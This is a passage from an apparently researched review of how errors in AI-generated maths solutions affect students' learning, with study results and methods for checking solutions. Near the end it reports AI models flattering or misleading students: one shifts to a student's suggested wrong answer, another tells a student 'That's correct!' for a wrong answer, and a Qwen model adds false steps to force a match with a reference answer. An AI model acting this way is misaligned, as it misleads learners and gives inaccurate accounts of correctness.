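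No study appears to have shown students a correct derivative followed by a wrong simplification and counted how many noticed. Trials of erroneous feedback in mathematics tutoring, such as *When LLMs Hallucinate*, focus on its effects on learners. The existing evidence also leaves unclear whether the wrong simplification would be easier or harder to notice than other errors. Students have known the algebra for longer than the calculus, which should help them, but someone studying the product rule is likely to concentrate on the rule and skim the algebra after it.

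### How much checking happens in ordinary homework

Students often have practical reasons not to check solutions. The students in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* were under severe time pressure and disliked tutoring dialogues they could not skip. They wanted the answer first so they could decide whether the problem was worth more time. The researchers consider this a rational way to manage homework, but it means students decide how carefully to read a solution before they know whether it contains an error.

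Students now spend less time on word problems in the online platform ALEKS, which suggests that many spend very little time on some of their work. The full analysis in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025. College students' time on word problems fell by an average of 27%. Rismanchian believes that some students who spend only seconds on a problem pull the average down, FutureEd reports.

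A small share of students copying problems into a chatbot would be enough to explain the decline in average time. Suppose solving a word problem takes four minutes, while copying it into a chatbot and pasting back the answer takes 20 seconds. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times a lot of weight, so copying about one problem in eight would produce the whole decline among college students. Students who finish in 20 seconds would not have time to check a page of algebra.

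The researchers also looked at what students could do without AI, using 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised college placement tests. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% compared with graphing problems. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a student who had been right 80% of the time would now be right 75% of the time. FutureEd describes a fall from about 80% to about 60%, which would be a much larger drop in the odds. The 25% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% drop to a 44% drop.

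On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. This contrast is hard to explain without AI, because a weaker curriculum or less able students should have lowered both sets of results. This evidence is also indirect, and the practice data and the placement tests came from different groups of students. The researchers did not examine wrong AI solutions. The rise suggests that the answers students copied were mostly right, so the loss of skill probably came mainly from skipping the work. Rismanchian and colleagues use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny, and a student who does this will accept a wrong solution as readily as a right one.

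Teachers are unlikely to discover from homework marks that students are missing errors in AI solutions. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which 75 randomly chosen students got access to AI help earlier than 78 others. The early group's homework scores were 2.56 points higher after adjustment for earlier homework. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

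## What wrong solutions do to learning

An error in an AI solution may lose a student one homework mark and have no other effect. The harm lasts only if the student later does worse when solving problems without the AI. Some researchers expect this, because a wrong solution can teach students a wrong rule. Others think a wrong solution can make students think harder and learn more. Experiments offer some support for both views.

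### Two opposite expectations

A beginner can learn a false step from a worked solution as easily as a sound method. A student who sees 1/(4t²) become 16/(64t⁴) in Sonnet 4.5's solution may conclude that only the numbers need adjusting when two fractions are put over a common denominator, and then lose a power of t when doing the next exercise alone.

The same line could also be useful. A student who substitutes t = 10 finds that the first fraction is 100 times as large as the second and has to find the missing t². That student may then understand common denominators better than one who read a correct solution without stopping.

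It matters a great deal whether the student notices the error. Li and colleagues found that the errors their statistics learners missed harmed learning. A wrong solution can teach a wrong rule or improve understanding only if the student reads it. A student who copies it unread still misses the practice, and in a later exam this can look just like the effect of a wrong rule.

### Feedback that was always wrong

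Marlene Steinbach and colleagues tested the effect of errors directly in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Three groups got feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of it, and the fourth got no feedback. The learners worked on twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives on an open-source tutoring platform. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards that favors a particular result.

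| Group | Gain from pre-test to post-test | Compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Not significant | – |
| No errors | Significant | Larger gain |
| Errors in half the feedback | Not significant | No significant difference in gain |
| Errors in all the feedback | Significant | Larger gain, more time, more confusion |

Learners whose feedback was always wrong learned more than those who got none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought about it more deeply. The extra time and confusion fit this explanation, as do the learners' ratings of the feedback's accuracy, which were lower in the groups with more errors. Learners with high prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

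Prior knowledge made a significant difference to the accuracy ratings but not to the learning gains. This fits less well with the idea that noticing errors helped, because learners with high prior knowledge should then have gained more from wrong feedback than the others did. The trial may have been too small to detect such a difference.

It is odd that the group with 50% errors showed no significant gain, since half of its feedback was correct. The correct feedback may have led these learners to trust the wrong feedback too, whereas a learner whose feedback is always wrong soon has reason to distrust it. If so, students using current models could be misled in the same way, since these models are right far more than half the time and give even less reason for suspicion.

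Chance is at least as good an explanation. If the groups were equal in size, each had 63 learners. A comparison of two groups that size would detect a difference of half a standard deviation 80% of the time and would often miss a smaller one. Two gains also do not necessarily differ significantly just because one is significant and the other is not. Two of the trial's researchers had already reported a similar result in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), which compared ChatGPT's help with human-written help and with no help among 274 participants. Only ChatGPT's help produced significantly larger gains than no help, but its gains did not differ significantly from those produced by human-written help.

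The tests in Steinbach's trial are another reason for caution, because each lesson used the same two questions before and after practice. Learners could improve by remembering an answer, without being able to solve a new problem. The group without feedback also saw the questions twice, so familiarity alone cannot explain why two of the other groups gained more. But the feedback could have helped learners with those questions without teaching them a method that works on other problems.

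Wrong feedback can also contain useful information. Suppose a student gives 3x² + 6x + 1 as a derivative, and the feedback marks it incorrect but explains the mistake wrongly. The student knows to try again and may find the sign error without using the explanation. *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023) describes this problem in an earlier comparison of hints, where the measured gains combined the effect of the hints with the effect of being told immediately whether an answer was right. It proposes adding a group that is told only whether its answers are correct. Steinbach's trial had no such group. If the always-wrong feedback still showed learners which answers were right, that may account for some or all of their gain.

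The abstract contradicts itself on how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, those who got only wrong feedback rated it more useful than the groups with 0% and 50% errors did. According to a later sentence, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The earlier sentence is probably the mistake, because the later one fits better with the accuracy ratings and supports the abstract's argument that researchers should measure learning instead of relying on impressions. Such ratings are a doubtful guide in any case. In *The Future of Feedback*, a report on a meeting of 50 researchers, Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026) note recent evidence that students may judge feedback by the credibility of its source instead of its quality.

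The trial is good evidence that wrong feedback does not always prevent learning, but much weaker evidence that errors help. The group given error-free feedback also improved, without the extra time and confusion, so there is no reason to prefer wrong feedback.

### The kind of error matters

Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, also found that people can learn from wrong explanations. In one experiment, some participants saw language model explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These participants' learning gains fell between those of participants who saw only the correct answer and those who saw correct explanations.

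An explanation with an arithmetic slip may still show the right method. Similarly, a student may still learn the product rule from a solution that applies it correctly but loses a sign while simplifying. The student could also learn the algebra mistake, and a test on the product rule might not reveal it. A solution that uses the wrong rule from the start is much less useful.

AI can also do harm by agreeing with a student's mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites 2023 research by Li and others, which found that feedback calling a wrong answer correct was harmful to students and harder for them to detect. This makes sense because a student whose wrong answer is approved has no reason to recheck it, unlike a student who has to reconcile a correct answer with the AI's rejection of it. Many teenagers use AI to check their own answers, so this kind of error could affect many of them. It also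 leaves little room for the useful confusion that Steinbach and colleagues describe.

### Examples labelled as wrong

Long before chatbots, researchers gave students wrong solutions on purpose. Julie Booth and colleagues (2013) did this with students who were learning to solve linear equations in an intelligent tutoring system for algebra. Alongside their usual practice, the students studied correct and incorrect examples and had to explain them. An item of this kind might show

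4x + 3 = 11
4x = 14

with a label saying that the solution is wrong. The student then has to explain that the solver added 3 to the right side when both sides needed 3 subtracted.

In Booth's experiments, students who explained examples during practice understood the concepts better than those who only practiced. Incorrect examples seemed especially helpful, whether students saw only incorrect ones or a mix of correct and incorrect ones. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites this work as evidence that correcting wrong solutions can deepen understanding more than studying only correct ones.

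The benefit of working with errors may take time to appear. Bruce McLaren and colleagues (2015) taught 390 middle school students about decimals. Some students found, explained and fixed errors, while others solved the same problems. The two groups did about equally well immediately afterwards, but those who had worked with errors did better on a test a week later. A trial that tests students only at the end of a session could miss an effect like this.

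The effect of wrong solutions also depends on what learners already know. In experiments on probability, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl (2007) found that mixing wrong solutions with correct ones helped learners who already knew a fair amount to solve unfamiliar problems, while those who knew little did better with correct solutions only. Even deliberate errors may therefore not suit beginners, who depend most on worked solutions.

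Labeling an error changes the student's task, so this research doesn't show that unlabeled AI errors are harmless or even good for students. A student who knows that 4x = 14 is wrong can put all their effort into explaining why, but one who gets the same line from a chatbot has to suspect it first, usually while trying to finish the exercise. If the student spots the error, nobody confirms that the correction is right.

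A teacher also chooses which errors to show. Adding a number that should be subtracted is a common mistake, so a student who explains it is working on an error they might well make. AI errors are unplanned and may involve a step the student has no trouble with or has never studied. A teacher who finds an unmarked error can label it and bring it to class, but then most of the benefit comes from the teacher.

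### Telling students that the AI may be wrong

Chatbots often carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. This is a much weaker warning than a label on a wrong solution, because it applies equally to every line and most lines are correct.

*From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) describes a physics trial that took such a notice further. The researchers presented the AI as a fellow student and told participants that it could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly. Among 165 students, those who discussed physics misconceptions with this "AI Peer" scored an average of 10.5 percentage points higher on the post-test than a control group. Students can evidently learn from an AI they know is unreliable. However, the control group discussed the history of physics, so the trial does not show whether the warning itself helped. Testing that would require a third group that used the same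 AI without the warning.

Nagashima and colleagues did isolate the effect of a warning. In autumn 2025, 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo practised systems of linear equations with a tutoring system in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. All the students received a message with an instruction to read the hints carefully. Some, chosen at random, received a version that also warned that Maddox could make mistakes. The warning was false, because people had written all the hints in advance and they contained no errors.

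The warned students asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, and the others for 0.75. The groups did not differ significantly in error rates or time per step. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned students may have been reflecting more on the guidance or on their own uncertainty. But the extra hints came from the same fox they had just been warned about, so the warning seems to have made them rely on it more. Class cancellations kept many students from taking the post-test, so the researchers did not report test results, and the effect on learning remains unknown.

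### A trial in a Turkish high school

The best-known evidence of harm from an AI mathematics tutor comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

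The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, similar to ChatGPT at the time. The third had a guarded tutor, also based on GPT-4, whose instructions included the correct solution to each problem and common student mistakes. It was instructed to give hints without revealing the full solution.

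An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the underlying scores. In the table, the figures for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

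The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores. These percentages are relative to low starting scores, so the 17% loss is 5.4 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. For the guarded tutor, the interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2.

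Students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the guarded tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam, but they had not. Students therefore cannot rely on their own impressions to judge whether AI practice is working, and they cannot rely on high practice scores either.

### Errors or copying?

Bastani and colleagues sent the plain chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. The chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its method was partly or wholly wrong in 42% of cases, and in another 8% the method was right but the arithmetic was wrong.

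The plain chatbot's frequent errors may have caused the exam loss, but the trial cannot confirm this. Unlike the plain chatbot, the guarded tutor had the correct solutions and also withheld them from students, so comparing the two groups cannot show which difference protected exam scores. The trial did not include a chatbot that gives students correct solutions, or a tutor that gives hints but often gets the mathematics wrong, and one of these would be needed to separate the two effects.

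Bastani and colleagues tried to separate the harm caused by GPT-4's errors from the harm caused by students copying its answers. They compared problems, because GPT-4 did much worse on some practice problems than on others. If its errors had misled students, students should have done especially badly on the exam problems that matched its worst practice problems. During practice, the estimated benefit of the plain chatbot falls by 45 points out of 100 as the rate of wrong methods goes from 0% to 100%. On the matching exam problems, the corresponding fall is only 2.9 points and is not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that students were mainly using the chatbot as a "crutch", copying its answers without learning from them.

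The estimates are less decisive than this suggests. For problems that the chatbot never got wrong, they imply an exam loss of 3.5 points. Wrong methods add 0.42 × 2.9 points and wrong arithmetic adds 0.08 × 9.9 points, which gives

3.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 5.5 points,

almost exactly the overall loss. Taken at face value, a little over a third of the harm came from errors and the rest from something else, presumably copying. But the margins are wide. The data are also compatible with no harm from wrong methods at all, or with wrong methods causing most of the loss.

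The guarded tutor is a check on this analysis. It had the correct solutions and rarely made mistakes, so the plain chatbot's error rate should have made no difference to the guarded tutor's users. Yet the same calculation for the guarded tutor gives exam effects of −8.6 points for wrong methods and +9.5 points for wrong arithmetic. The problems that GPT-4 found difficult evidently differed from the others in ways unrelated to students reading its errors. Since these differences alone can produce effects of this size, the analysis cannot reliably detect a harmful effect of errors or rule one out.

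Bastani and colleagues also argue that students who read the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors than the errors in method, because they knew arithmetic well. Both kinds of error reduced practice scores by similar amounts, which suggests that students were copying. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a student can read a solution to learn the method and still skim the arithmetic, or know a rule without noticing an error that breaks it.

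The students' messages are stronger evidence. Students with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer, and all but a small share of their conversations included such a request or a message that only repeated the question. Students with the guarded tutor wrote more messages per problem, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or shared their own attempts. It is hard to learn a wrong method from a solution without reading it, so copying probably did more harm than errors in this trial. However, the messages do not show how carefully students read the answers, and some students may have both copied and been misled.

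Whether errors or copying caused the exam loss matters for current models, which make far fewer errors on high school problems than GPT-4 did in 2023. Better models would have removed most of the loss by now if errors had caused it, but not if copying had. A chatbot that is nearly always right may even make copying more attractive. In the placement tests that Rismanchian and colleagues analysed, unsupervised scores rose while supervised scores fell, which also suggests copying.

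Practice with AI does not always harm learning. In *On the Effectiveness of Prompt-Moderated LLMs for Math Tutoring*, Steindl, Brunner and colleagues (2025) found that in university-level mathematics, both groups with access to a language model did better than the control group once that access was removed. The reason may be that university students are more motivated to understand a solution than to finish an exercise, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

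Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested adding an AI tutor to ordinary computer-based practice in schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Right after a student made a mistake, the tutor went through the solution one step at a time. They conclude that such a tutor can add value, but that this depends on a structure that turns students' mistakes into chances to learn. According to FutureEd, students who had the tutor combined with mastery learning, which means practising a skill until they can do it, spent more time on each question than any other group.

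## Checking a solution before the student relies on it

Beginners often miss a wrong line even when they read carefully, so a good check should not depend on the student noticing it. The quickest check takes a student a minute with a calculator. Others need software, more answers from a model, or a teacher's time. Different checks miss different errors, so it matters which one a student or tutoring product uses.

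### Substituting a number

If substituting the same number into two lines of a simplification gives different values, there is an error between those lines. In the Sonnet 4.5 solution that lost a t², the correct derivative was −(3 + 16t²)/(64t⁴) and the final answer was −19/(64t⁴). At t = 2, the first equals −67/1024 and the second equals −19/1024, so they are not equivalent.

A student checking the solution doesn't have the correct derivative, but can put the same number into each line of the working:

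| Line | Value at t = 2 | Value at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3/(64t⁴) − 1/(4t²) | −67/1024 | −19/64 |
| −3/(64t⁴) − 16/(64t⁴) | −19/1024 | −19/64 |
| −19/(64t⁴) | −19/1024 | −19/64 |

At t = 2 the value changes between the first line and the second, which is where the t² disappeared.

All three lines agree at t = 1 because every power of 1 is 1, so a missing t² makes no difference. Subtracting the wrong expression from the right one gives (1 − t²)/(4t⁴), which is zero only at t = 1 and t = −1. Every other number except 0, where neither expression is defined, shows the error. Zero is also a poor choice for checking polynomials, since it removes every term except the constant. For example, 3x² − 6x + 1 and 3x² + 6x + 1 both equal 1 at x = 0.

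A program can pick the number at random, and a result called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma then limits the chance of an unlucky pick. Let P be a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere, and choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers. Then

Pr(P = 0) ≤ d/|S|,

where |S| is how many numbers the set contains. Here P is the difference between the two expressions after clearing the fractions. In the example, multiplying the difference by 64t⁴ leaves 16 − 16t², which has degree 2. If the program picks a whole number from 1 to 100, the bound is 2%. (The true chance is 1%, because −1 is not in the set.) With two independent picks, the chance of missing the error both times is at most 0.04%. Long expressions are not much harder to test, since a polynomial of degree 50 and a choice of a million numbers give a bound of 0.005%.

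The lemma covers polynomials and fractions made from them, which is most of school algebra, but not sines, exponentials or logarithms. For example, sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so a test that used only whole numbers wouldn't detect that a solution had dropped this term. Testing decimals such as 1.37 avoids this, but rounding can then make two equal expressions differ in the last few digits, so the program has to allow a small margin.

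Comparing lines also misses any error made before the first line compared. If the derivative was wrong from the start and the model simplified it correctly, every later line will agree. The student can test the derivative itself by estimating the slope from the original function, f(t) = (1 + 16t²)/(4t)³. A calculator gives f(2.01) ≈ 0.126302 and f(1.99) ≈ 0.127611, so the slope near t = 2 is about

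(0.126302 − 0.127611)/0.02 ≈ −0.065.

This estimate matches −67/1024 (about −0.065) and rules out −19/1024 (about −0.019). It tests the differentiation and the simplification together, without any algebra. If the student copies the function from the worksheet rather than from the chatbot's solution, the estimate will usually also catch cases where the chatbot misread the problem.

A student can check the answer to an equation by substituting it into the original. This catches a wrong answer but not a missing one. For example, dividing x² = 5x by x gives x = 5, which passes the check, but omits the other solution, x = 0.

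### Comparing each line with the one before

A computer algebra system can compare neighbouring lines without substituting numbers. It subtracts one line from the other and simplifies the difference by exact rules. If the result is zero, the step is valid. For the faulty step in Sonnet 4.5's solution, the result is (1 − t²)/(4t⁴), so the system marks that step as wrong. The next step, from 3 and 16 to 19, passes. Because a function does not generally equal its derivative, the system has to recognise the differentiation step, differentiate the earlier line itself and compare the derivative with the next line.

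STACK, an online assessment system for mathematics, applies this kind of check to students' own working. In an example from STACK's *Reasoning by Equivalence*, a student solves a quadratic equation in three lines:

x² − 4x − 5 = 0
(x + 1)(x − 5) = 0
x = −1 or x = 5

Two equations are equivalent if they have the same solutions. According to STACK's *Equivalence reasoning*, the software puts a check mark beside a line that follows from the previous one and a question mark where the equivalence fails. The same test would work on a chatbot's solution if someone typed it into STACK.

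A lot of school mathematics is line-by-line algebra. Sangwin (2019), in *Proof*, reports that it accounted for 36% of the marks in a set of International Baccalaureate examinations and 27% in the 2015 Scottish Higher. The remaining marks depend on work that an equivalence check does not cover, such as graphs, explanations and setting up the problem.

Even algebraic steps can be hard to check when the domain matters. Subtracting x + 3 from (x² − 9)/(x − 3) gives zero, although the fraction has no value at x = 3. STACK works out the domain of each line and shows it to the student, but STACK's *Equivalence assessment* notes that the software accepts steps that enlarge the domain without warning. Rewriting √(x²) as x is more serious, because the step is correct for positive x but changes the value from 3 to −3 at x = −3. To check it, the program needs the values of x that the exercise allows,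 which the solution may not state. STACK's *Equivalence reasoning input* lists ignoring the domain as a common student habit. More advanced written solutions also tend to leave out conditions, for example that a quantity is positive or not zero. *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark of single steps in mathematical analysis, requires models to prove these conditions.

A strict check can also reject good work. Squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x gives x + 2 = x², which has the solutions 2 and −1, although only 2 solves the original equation. The program rejects the step because the two lines are not equivalent, but the step is acceptable if the worked solution later discards −1.

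The program has to read the solution before it can check anything. Chatbots write for people, with words between the formulas. Their notation can also be ambiguous, since an expression typed as 1/4t² could mean 1/(4t²) or t²/4. If the program picks the wrong meaning, it may mark a correct step as an error.

In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can always decide whether an expression is zero everywhere if it may combine a variable, rational numbers, π and ln 2 with sines, exponentials and absolute values. This theoretical limit doesn't affect polynomials and their fractions, because multiplying them out always settles the question. With harder expressions, a program may fail to recognise a true zero, much as SymPy could not reduce two of ASyMOB's disguised versions of 1. The program should then report that the result is undecided, or test the expression with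 random numbers instead.

The main limitation of a line-by-line check for students is that it tests only the steps, so it will pass a solution that starts from a misread photograph or the wrong equation. STACK has a test that also compares the first line with the teacher's, allowing for little more than a different order of terms. This works for exercises a teacher has prepared, but not for any problem a student might photograph. The last line also needs its own test, because a solution can have only valid steps and still stop before reaching the required form.

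*LeanTutor* (2026) describes a tutor for mathematical proofs that uses a language model for the conversation and a theorem prover for the reasoning. A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. This check is stricter than comparing lines because the prover rejects a proof with a missing condition. The problem must still be translated accurately into the prover's language, and a mistranslation has the same effect as a misread photograph.

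### Taking a majority vote

A model can give different solutions to the same problem, so a program can collect several and keep the most common final answer. Researchers call this self-consistency.

Pardos and Bhandari generated ten ChatGPT 3.5 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. The problems came from three algebra textbooks and one statistics textbook. Six undergraduates marked the solutions and recorded whether the most common answer was right, choosing at random if two answers tied. The study used the December 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5, so its error rates are out of date.

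| Course | Problems | Errors with one solution | Errors after a vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

With 11 or 15 problems, a single error would be more than 2%. The low figures are possible because they are averages over the six markers, who sometimes disagreed. The samples are small, but the drop in algebra is too large to be due to chance.

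Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes lead to a dozen different wrong answers, the right answer will usually still get the most votes. But if all the mistakes lead to the same wrong answer, the right one will win a vote of eleven solutions only about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Voting is therefore better at correcting occasional slips than a misunderstanding that the model repeats. This may be why it helped less in statistics, where more depends on interpreting the question. Deutsch and Oca's results with GPT-5.1 show that newer models can repeat mistakes too. On some physics questions, the model chose the same wrong answer every time. The derivative benchmark allowed only one attempt per problem, so it can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 would have dropped the t² again.

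The vote compares only final answers, so the winning solution may still contain a false step. Many of the tutoring dialogues that Gupta and colleagues examined reached the right answer despite a mistake on the way, although this didn't happen in Pardos and Bhandari's data, where every rejected solution had both wrong working and a wrong answer. The program also has to count equivalent expressions as the same answer, or it will split the correct votes between −3/(64t⁴) − 1/(4t²) and −(3 + 16t²)/(64t⁴). Generating ten solutions costs about ten times as much as generating one.

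To compare ChatGPT with human-written hints, the study recruited adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They took a three-question test, practised on five problems and then took the same test again.

| Help during practice | First test | Second test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's solutions | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |
| Human-written hints | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
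| No hints | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |

The ChatGPT group's lead over the group with human-written hints was not significant, and the ChatGPT group started about ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. The group without hints still learned whether each answer was right and could ask to see the final answer, so the ChatGPT group's extra gain over that group probably came from the explanations.

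Participants in the learning experiment saw single solutions that one of the researchers had read beforehand, and she had removed every problem for which ChatGPT's solution was wrong. Reading a solution took her about 38 seconds on average, or 47 minutes for the whole set. The experiment shows that correct solutions from a weak model could teach algebra about as well as human hints did, but it provides no evidence about errors that survive a vote.

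### Asking a model to check

A student can paste a solution into a chatbot and ask whether it is right, and a tutoring product can have a second model read each solution before the student sees it. Either model can work with ordinary language, so it might catch a solution that sets up a word problem incorrectly, which algebra software would pass. But it can also accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one.

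*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in a solution known to contain one. The test used 1,002 wrong solutions to school word problems, with about six steps each, and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems, with about 13 steps each. In some trials the model also received a correct reference solution. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model named exactly the right step.

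| Model | School problems | School problems, with reference | Harder problems | Harder problems, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 18.3 | – | 9.5 | – |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 24.1 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 21.9 | 28.5 |

A reference solution helped most of the models, but less than one might expect. It often used a different method or number of steps from the student's solution, so the models could not compare the two line by line. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the student's wrong solution, keeping its approach and changing only what was necessary. This raised the best score on the harder problems to 51.1%.

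The mathematics-trained Qwen model did worse with this method than with no help, because it often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later so that the result matched the correct answer it had been given. In one case, it failed to correct a step that it could solve when given the problem by itself. Across all the models, being able to solve a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution.

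The test is stricter than a student needs, because naming the step after the error counts as a failure even though it would still warn the student that something nearby is wrong. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o corrected about 91% of wrong student solutions, far more than the share in which it named the first wrong step in this test. All of these models date from 2024. Every solution in the test was wrong, so the scores don't measure how often a model would object to a correct one.

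False alarms were a main concern of Imran and Bulathwela (2026) in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*. They used 20,964 answers from the Eedi platform, each with a short explanation by the student. In 343 of them (1.6%), the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because "there are negatives". This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. Two questions with this kind of coincidence accounted for 71% of the cases. The numbers in these questions hide the misconception, just as t = 1 hides the missing t², and a question writer can avoid the problem by choosing different ones.

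Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected 84% of these cases, compared with 57% for a small model trained specifically for the task. It also raised about four false alarms for each real case it found. The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Flash 400 flawed solutions written by a language model, which is closer to what a student using a chatbot would see. It detected 93.5% of the flaws when the final answer was wrong and 83% when the final answer was right. Models, like people, evidently have more trouble spotting a false step when the final answer is correct.

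Imran and Bulathwela's follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), tested Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google that can run on a home computer. It also detected 84% of the cases where a student reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the students whose reasoning was sound. In 1,000 answers, there would be about 16 such cases, and the model would find 13 of them. It would also flag 108 of the roughly 600 students who had done everything right, or about eight false alarms for each real case it found. When the model wasn't given a description of the expected method, the false alarm rate rose to 25.4% and detection stayed the same. The researchers suggest following up a flag with a question to the student. If the flag is wrong, a question is less likely to do harm than a correction.

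Models have particular trouble with valid but unusual steps. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 516 positions from a university logic course in which students build proofs one step at a time. Each model proposed a next step and then judged it, and the researchers checked the judgments against a complete map of the valid steps. All seven were nearly perfect at confirming steps on the shortest route to the conclusion. The table shows how they did on other steps.

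| Model | False rejection of valid detours | False acceptance of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.7% | 28.3% |
| Mistral Large | 26.3% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1% | 6.5% |

The models at the bottom of the table were mostly biased toward either accepting or rejecting. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted most of what it checked, and Llama 3.3 rejected nearly everything that departed from the shortest route, although its figures rest on fewer than 50 cases. Giving the checker the full correct step made almost no difference. Having another copy of the model review the first one's feedback didn't reliably help either, since the second copy often repeated the mistake.

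The high rates of false acceptance are less surprising given that each model was judging its own steps. A model that misapplies a rule when writing a step will probably make the same mistake when checking it. A chatbot checking its own algebra has the same problem, so a different model is likely to be a better checker. However, these models were tested on propositional logic and none was current by late 2026, so the results may not apply to newer models doing algebra.

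In earlier tests on real tutoring systems, *TutorGym* (2025) had four models from 2024 grade individual student steps, and none did better than chance at recognising the incorrect ones. *DICE* (2026) gives a newer example from a simulated lesson, in which a model trained for tutoring replied "That's correct!" to a wrong answer. However, the strongest models of late 2026 can find subtle mistakes in at least some settings, as GPT-6 Astra's physics results showed when the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. Nobody seems to have measured how well such models check ordinary homework.

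The wording of the question also affects a model's verdict. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a student's guess, such as "Is it C?" The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost 15 percentage points of accuracy when the guess was wrong and gained almost as many when it was right. Across the conditions that included a student's suggestion, it switched to a suggested answer on 18.8% of questions, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and 4.4% for GPT-4o. On one question, its probability of choosing the correct option fell from 64% to 1% when the student suggested a different one.

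The models had to reply with a single letter without working anything out first, which probably made them easier to sway. Even so, a student gains little from asking whether −19/(64t⁴) is right, because a yes may only reflect the answer suggested in the question. It is safer to open a new chat, ask for the derivative without mentioning an answer, and compare the two results at t = 2.

### Having a person read it first

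*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a classroom trial in which teachers reviewed a model's messages before students saw them. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, some received a pre-written hint and others chatted with a tutor. In a randomly chosen share of the chats, Google's LearnLM, then based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, drafted the messages, and one of 17 qualified teachers approved, edited or replaced each draft.

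LearnLM's instructions included the question, the student's wrong answer, the likely misconception and an explanation of the correct answer, so it didn't have to solve the problems. This should have made errors rarer than in a chat about a problem that was new to the model.

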